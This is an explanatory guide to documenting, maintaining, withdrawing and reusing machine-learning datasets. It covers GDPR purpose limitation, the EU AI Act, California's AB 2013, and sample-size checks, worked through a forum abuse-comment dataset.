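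Keeping test questions private prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes, so they must trust whoever runs the test. The forum operators want other people to use their random sample of 10,000 comments, so they could put it in a password-protected file and print the password beside the link. People could open the file easily, but most programs that collect web pages would not. The operators should also include a canary string in the data in case someone shares a copy without the password protection.

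### Upkeep after release

Producers cannot foresee most of these problems at release. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend stewardship, in which someone continues to monitor how people use the data and adjusts the documentation, licence or access. They acknowledge that this adds work to a job that already earns little credit, and some dataset creators told them it might discourage people from making datasets at all.

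#### Tracking uses

The first difficulty is finding out who uses the data. Peng and colleagues found that none of the 38 datasets used by papers in their sample had a permanent identifier, such as the DOIs that journals give to articles, and five had no name. Only six of 60 sampled papers gave a web address or other way to get the data, and in 42 of 446 cases the researchers could not work out which dataset a paper meant.

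A producer can prevent much of this confusion by choosing a distinctive name, providing a sentence for others to cite, and storing the data in a repository that issues DOIs. According to Wu and colleagues, 34 of the NeurIPS papers used Zenodo, which issues DOIs and records versions. More papers, 44, used personal and laboratory websites, which often lack version records and whose addresses may stop working when someone moves.

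If the dataset had a name and an identifier, the forum operators could use them to search for new papers twice a year and spend an afternoon reading how people had used the comments. If three teams had estimated the rate of abuse from the comments, the warning about the half-and-half mixture would probably be in the wrong place.

#### Revising the statement

A statement of intended use needs revision when people find a new misuse, or when the data no longer serve their original purpose. SWE-bench Verified is an example of the second case. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and 18 months later it stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. One reason was contamination. Another was that OpenAI had rechecked 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. It published this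 evidence and recommended another benchmark.

The announcement also limits its verdict to the most capable models. Someone developing a much weaker model has the evidence to decide whether the old problems are still informative for it. The Labeled Faces producers also gave reasons for their warning, but they let commercial results accumulate for years before issuing it. Dating each revision and keeping the earlier versions lets a reader see which advice was current when a paper came out.

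#### Announcing a withdrawal

A withdrawn dataset needs a page that still works. It should tell people what happened, what to do with their copies, and whether the request covers derivatives and trained models. Suppose the forum operators discovered addresses in their published comments. They could write:

> We withdrew version 1 of this dataset in November 2026 because 140 comments contain members' home addresses. Please delete your copy and any derivative that includes those comments. Do not publish new models trained on version 1. If you already use such a model to rank comments, test whether it can reproduce addresses before you continue. Version 2 omits the 140 comments and is otherwise unchanged. The licence and the statement of intended use remain available below.

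The operators should send this to everyone who registered and to the makers of every derivative they know of, because most of the later use of DukeMTMC went through derivatives. They should also ask the sites that host copies to display it.

Some users will miss a producer's notice, so Peng and colleagues want conferences to ask authors to name every dataset they used, justify the choice, certify that they followed the dataset's terms, and check whether the producer has withdrawn it. Reviewers can then easily ask why a paper depends on data that its producer has asked everyone to delete, though they can do little about a company that ignores a notice in private.

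## Deciding whether an existing dataset suits a new task

Anyone considering an existing dataset for a new task has to ask whether they may use it that way and whether the data suit the task, and the answers can differ. Researchers were free to test reconstruction algorithms on finished MRI images, but the images were unsuitable for those tests. The Pima diabetes records worked well for comparing algorithms, but the patients had given their information for research on their illness.

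It makes sense to check whether the new use is allowed before testing the dataset, because good test results don't make a use lawful. Checking the licence is only part of this, since data protection law applies whatever the licence allows.

Two proposals for using the forum's 10,000 comments show how to apply both questions. The forum's new owner wants to train a model that removes abusive comments before any moderator sees them. A software company wants to train a classifier on the same comments and use it to count abusive answers from the company's chatbot.

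### Permission: purpose limitation

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Forum comments often count even without usernames, because searching for a distinctive sentence online may reveal its author. The regulation exempts purely household activities, among other things, but has no general exemption for posts that people have made public. It also applies to organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

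Article 5(1)(b) contains the rule of purpose limitation. Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A new purpose is therefore allowed if it is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging this, though an organisation may have to consider others too:

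| Factor | Automatic removal on the same forum | Testing the company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, since both enforce the forum's rules | Weak |
| Context of collection, including the relationship with the people concerned | Members expect the forum to moderate them | Members have had no dealings with the company |
| Nature of the data | Some comments reveal religion, politics or health | The same |
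| Possible consequences for those people | The forum may wrongly delete their posts | Few, unless the company leaks the comments |
| Safeguards | Appeals to a human moderator | Removing names, and deleting the comments after the test |

The regulation doesn't assign weights to the factors, so the result is a judgement. The new owner probably has a stronger case than the company, whose product has almost nothing to do with why people posted on the forum. However, members stand to lose more from automatic removal than from the chatbot test. The company could ask the people who posted for consent, which would make the compatibility test unnecessary, or find text that isn't personal data.

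Processing personal data also needs a legal basis under Article 6(1), such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override. Article 9 generally bans processing data that reveal matters such as religious beliefs or health, with some exceptions. The company may well have a legitimate interest in testing its chatbot, but it would still have to explain why the test is compatible with the original purpose of moderating a forum.

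Researchers have more freedom, because Article 5(1)(b) does not treat later use for scientific research as incompatible, provided that they apply the safeguards in Article 89. PANELFIT's *Purpose compatibility*, a guide to the regulation, notes that it is still under discussion whether they must also consider the factors in Article 6(4). It can also be unclear who counts as a researcher, since no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). The exception probably covers a university team that studies online abuse, but a company that checks its own product and keeps the results to itself cannot count on it.

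### Permission: the AI Act and California's disclosure law

The EU's AI Act sets further requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those for remote biometric identification. A model that moderates a forum probably isn't one of them. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what the developers of high-risk systems must examine in their data:

- where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection
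- their assumptions about what the data measure and represent
- whether suitable data are available in sufficient quantity
- gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance, and how to address them

The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, they must reflect where and in what context people will use the system, and how those people behave. A combination of datasets can meet these requirements even if no single dataset does. Article 10 therefore allows off-label use, but developers must know the data's original purpose and check that the data suit the new system.

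The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. According to its preamble, compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. Most systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

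The same law added Article 4a, which is already in force. It lets AI developers, and organisations that use AI, process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. For example, the forum's new owner might want to check whether the model wrongly removes more comments by Muslim members than by others. The owner would first have to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate for this check. The owner could not share the sensitive data with anyone else and would have to delete them by the time the bias was corrected.

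Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper by Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, who argues that the exceptions in Article 10 of the AI Act weaken purpose limitation and the rules on sensitive data where people need them most. Lawmakers justify the exceptions on the grounds that detecting bias protects people from discrimination. Korff also concludes that the GDPR already sets strict limits on automated decisions by AI. The forum's new owner would have to check those limits separately.

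The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of the datasets they used. The summary must cover matters such as the sources or owners of the data, any personal information the datasets contain, and how they "further the intended purpose" of the system. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence*, the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

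The law defines training to include testing, validation and fine-tuning, so the company would probably have to list the forum comments even if it used them only to test its chatbot. The owner's removal model falls outside the law because it generates nothing. The law doesn't prohibit any reuse or require developers to disclose what a dataset was originally for. Someone reading the company's summary would learn why the company wanted the comments, but might not realise that the operators had collected them for something else.

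### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission put forward a separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, that would change the GDPR itself. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states' governments had agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's German news report *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions come after that, so the GDPR's existing rules about the purposes of data use still apply in December 2026.

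| Rule | What it means for a reused dataset | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 5 and 6(4) | The new purpose must be compatible with the original one | In force |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Developers of high-risk systems must examine the data's original purpose and suitability | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Sensitive data allowed for bias checks, under strict conditions | In force |
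| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI must disclose the data they used | In force |
| GDPR, Article 88bis | Developers could rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for AI | Proposed |

The most disputed change is the new Article 88bis, which would expressly allow organisations to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without asking for consent. KIberblick notes that many companies already rely on this basis, but its legality has been contested.

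A paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU also suggests treating reuse for scientific research as compatible without an additional test, which would end the uncertainty about Article 6(4). The paper defines research by principles such as independence, systematic method and verifiable results. In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe welcomes having a definition but asks that it depend on how people do the research, not on the research's expected contribution to innovation.

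Supporters of looser rules argue that the current ones are costly and unclear. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who expects the changes to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation." Some supporters wanted more, and in June 2026 Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* complained that the governments' draft at the time had moved much of the reform into explanatory passages and official guidance, which are not binding in the way a law's articles are.

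Critics think Article 88bis would remove most of the protection. noyb's *AI*, a statement by a privacy group, calls it "digital expropriation" and warns that companies could use decades of old chats and social media posts for almost anything involving AI. It adds that the safeguards mentioned in the article would apply even without it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a digital rights analysis of the proposal, warns of a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the governments also opposed the article, which they accepted six months later.

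As KIberblick describes it, Article 88bis concerns the legal basis for using data, and purpose limitation is a separate rule. If that is right, the chatbot company would still have to show that its test is compatible with the forum's purpose, and noyb goes too far in claiming that such uses would automatically be lawful. EDRi's concern is stronger, because a regulator that accepts AI development as a legitimate interest may also be quicker to find it compatible with the original purpose. The supporters are right that companies need legal certainty, but a strict rule could provide it just as well. Until the law changes, a user who wants to reuse personal data should write down a compatibility assessment under Article 6(4).

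### Suitability: five steps

Once the user has permission, the next job is to find out whether the data can support the new task:

1. Recover the original purpose from the documentation, or reconstruct it from the paper, the labels and the code.
2. Compare the population, setting, label meaning, processing and role with those of the new task.
3. Name the mismatch most likely to matter, and predict what mistakes it would cause.
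4. Look for those mistakes in fresh data from the new setting.
5. Use the data, relabel them, supplement them or reject them, and document the new purpose.

#### Reconstructing a lost purpose

Suppose the forum's statement of intended use is lost and a user has only the files. Exactly 5,000 comments are abusive and 5,000 are not, so somebody chose the proportions. The annotators' instructions cite the forum's rules by number, so the labels record broken rules, not whether the annotators were offended. Each comment is stored with the one it replies to, which suggests that context mattered. The training program measures how well the model orders comments, so the operators probably wanted a ranking.

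Any of these clues could be misleading, since the operators may have copied the program from another project. The user should ask the operators if possible, and otherwise mark the reconstructed purpose as a guess. The user also can't learn from the files what members agreed to or which uses the operators ruled out, so a reconstruction helps much more in judging whether the dataset suits the new task than whether that use is permitted.

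#### Comparing the tasks

| | Original use | Automatic removal | Testing the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Members' public comments | The same | Answers written by a chatbot |
| Setting | Moderators read a ranked queue | Nobody reads a comment before its removal | The company tests the chatbot before release |
| Label meaning | Breaks the forum's rules | Must mean "bad enough to remove" | Must mean "breaks the company's policy" |
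| Processing | One comment, with the one it answers | The same, if the live system supplies both | An answer may depend on a long conversation |
| Role | Training | Training, plus choosing a cut-off score | Evaluation |

Processing is the hardest row to fill in because documentation often omits steps, as happened with the padding in MRI images. A user can at least run a few new examples through the published program and check whether the results resemble the dataset's existing examples.

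#### Naming the mismatch

Most reused datasets will differ in several ways from the data the new task needs, and nobody has time to investigate every difference. The first differences to investigate are those that could change the decision about whether to use the dataset but wouldn't show up in scores on its own test set.

Automatic removal doesn't match the original use because no moderator reviews the comments the model flags. In the original use, a false alarm took a moderator a few seconds to dismiss, but now it removes a member's post. Because abuse is rare in live comments, false alarms could easily outnumber correct removals, even if the model did well on the balanced dataset.

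For the chatbot, the population matters most. An abusive forum comment is often short and full of slang, while a chatbot might argue in polite, fluent paragraphs that some group of people is inferior. A classifier trained on the comments could miss nearly all such answers, and the company could mistake the low number of flagged answers for evidence that its chatbot is safe.

### How many fresh examples to check

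The size of the fresh sample depends on what the user needs to know. Precision is cheap to measure. The user takes a random sample of flagged comments, checks them by hand and counts the abusive ones. The usual approximation for the uncertainty is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured share and n is the number of comments checked. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% margin, so if the user repeated the check many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would include the true share. The margin is widest when p is 0.5. With 400 comments, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 400) = 0.049, or about five percentage points. If precision is near 90%, the margin shrinks to about three.

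The share of abusive comments that the model catches is much harder to measure. The user cannot learn it from flagged comments alone, because those leave out the abusive comments that the model missed. If 2% of live comments are abusive, a random sample of 400 will contain only about eight abusive ones. If the model catches seven of those eight, the measured share is 87.5%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to more than 99%.

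| Sample | Abusive comments expected | What it measures | Margin at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 flagged comments | Depends on precision | Precision | About 5 points |
| 400 random comments | 8 | Share caught | About 35 points |
| 4,800 random comments | 96 | Share caught | About 10 points |

At ten seconds per comment, one person can check 400 comments in a little over an hour, but 4,800 would take more than 13 hours. Before starting, the user should therefore work out which of the two figures the decision depends on.

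The margins of error cover only chance variation in which comments were picked. They assume that the user picked the comments at random and judged them correctly. People who know the model flagged every comment may start to agree with it out of habit, so it helps to mix in some unflagged comments without identifying them.

### The two proposals tested

The forum's new owner mainly needs to know the model's precision, since moderators will still read whatever it leaves in the queue. The owner decides in advance that at least 95% of removals must be right, then runs the model for a month without letting it remove anything. Moderators check 400 random comments from those it would have removed. They answer "Should we remove this?" rather than "Is this abusive?", because removal is the decision the owner has to make.

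Suppose they would remove 312 of the 400. Precision is then 78%, plus or minus four points, so more than a fifth of the removals would be wrong. Of the 88 mistakes, 60 are jokes between friends or comments by members who quoted an insult to report it. The owner now knows that the dataset lacks harmless comments of these two kinds and could add some.

A quicker solution is to raise the cut-off score, so that the model removes only the clearest cases. The owner has to check the new cut-off on a new sample, because one chosen to look good on the first 400 comments will probably do worse on others. If moderators agree with 392 of another 400, precision is 98%, give or take about one and a half points. The owner can then use the data for automatic removal above that score and leave the rest to moderators.

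The company has a harder problem, because its chatbot may produce abuse only once in many thousands of answers. If people read 400 random answers and found no abuse, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%. The company would therefore learn very little about its classifier from reading random answers.

The company can instead write prompts meant to provoke abuse and have people label the answers until they have found 100 abusive ones. If the classifier catches only 35 of these, it catches about 35% of such answers, give or take nine points. The company should then reject the forum comments for this purpose, because a classifier that misses about two thirds of abusive answers cannot show that a chatbot rarely gives them. The chatbot answers labelled for this check are a better start for a new dataset, but they will not show how often ordinary users meet abuse, because the company provoked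 it.

The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with principles such as purpose limitation, which is one reason to keep a record of the decision. Colleagues who later inherit the model will need it too. The forum's new owner could write:

> The forum's previous operators labelled these 10,000 comments to train a model that ranks posts for moderators. We now also use them to train a model that automatically removes any comment it scores above 0.98. In November 2026, our moderators agreed with 392 of 400 such decisions. An earlier version with a lower cut-off often misclassified jokes and quoted insults as abuse, so moderators still decide on every comment that scores below 0.98. Members can appeal to a moderator. We keep our assessment under Article 6(4) of the GDPR with this note, and will repeat the check in May 2027.

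### Signs that a reuse is going wrong

A reuse that passed its first check can still fail later, and one that nobody checked may already be failing. These signs deserve attention:

- The model does well on the dataset's own test split and much worse on fresh examples.
- A crude rule does nearly as well as the model. If length alone separates most abusive comments from harmless ones, the model may have learned how somebody gathered the data.
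- The mistakes cluster in one group of people or one kind of comment.
- People who check the labels keep overruling them for the same reason, which suggests that the label means something different in the new task.
- The share of flagged comments jumps after a software update. The live system may now process text differently from the dataset.
- Members win more appeals than the check predicted.
- Colleagues begin to use the data for a third task because they worked for the second.

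None of these proves that the dataset is the cause. A jump in flagged comments may only mean that members are having a bad week. The forum's owner can find out by pausing automatic removal, checking another 400 flagged comments and going through the comparison table again to see what has changed.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because nobody will notice when a classifier misses an abusive answer in a private test. On a forum, by contrast, members will notice when the forum deletes their posts.

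### When to reuse data and when to collect more

Reusing a dataset saves the most work when the examples are rare. Finding 5,000 abusive comments would mean reading about 250,000 live ones, which would take nearly 700 hours at ten seconds each. Relabelling the existing 10,000 comments under another forum's rules would take about 28 hours, so even a user who distrusts every label may save a lot of time by keeping the comments. However, relabelling cannot fix a mismatch in the population, such as when the dataset contains forum comments but the new task involves chatbot answers.

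Privacy can favour either reusing a dataset or collecting a new one. The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, so it is hard to justify collecting thousands of new comments if the old ones would do. Reuse also avoids exposing more people to the risk of a leak. But the people in the old dataset may not have expected the new use, while someone who collects new data can ask for consent to that use. Reuse is therefore better for privacy when the purposes are clearly compatible, and new collection is better when they are very different and the people concerned can be asked.

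Reuse is also necessary for some comparisons. To find out whether this year's model is better than last year's, the forum has to run both on the same comments, and a researcher who wants to compare a method with published results needs the data behind those results. But the need for a comparison justifies reuse only if the old data measure something relevant, and COMPAS did not when it was used to test general fairness methods. Someone who needs both a comparison and a realistic estimate can report two scores, one on the old data and one on a fresh sample from the place where people will use the model.
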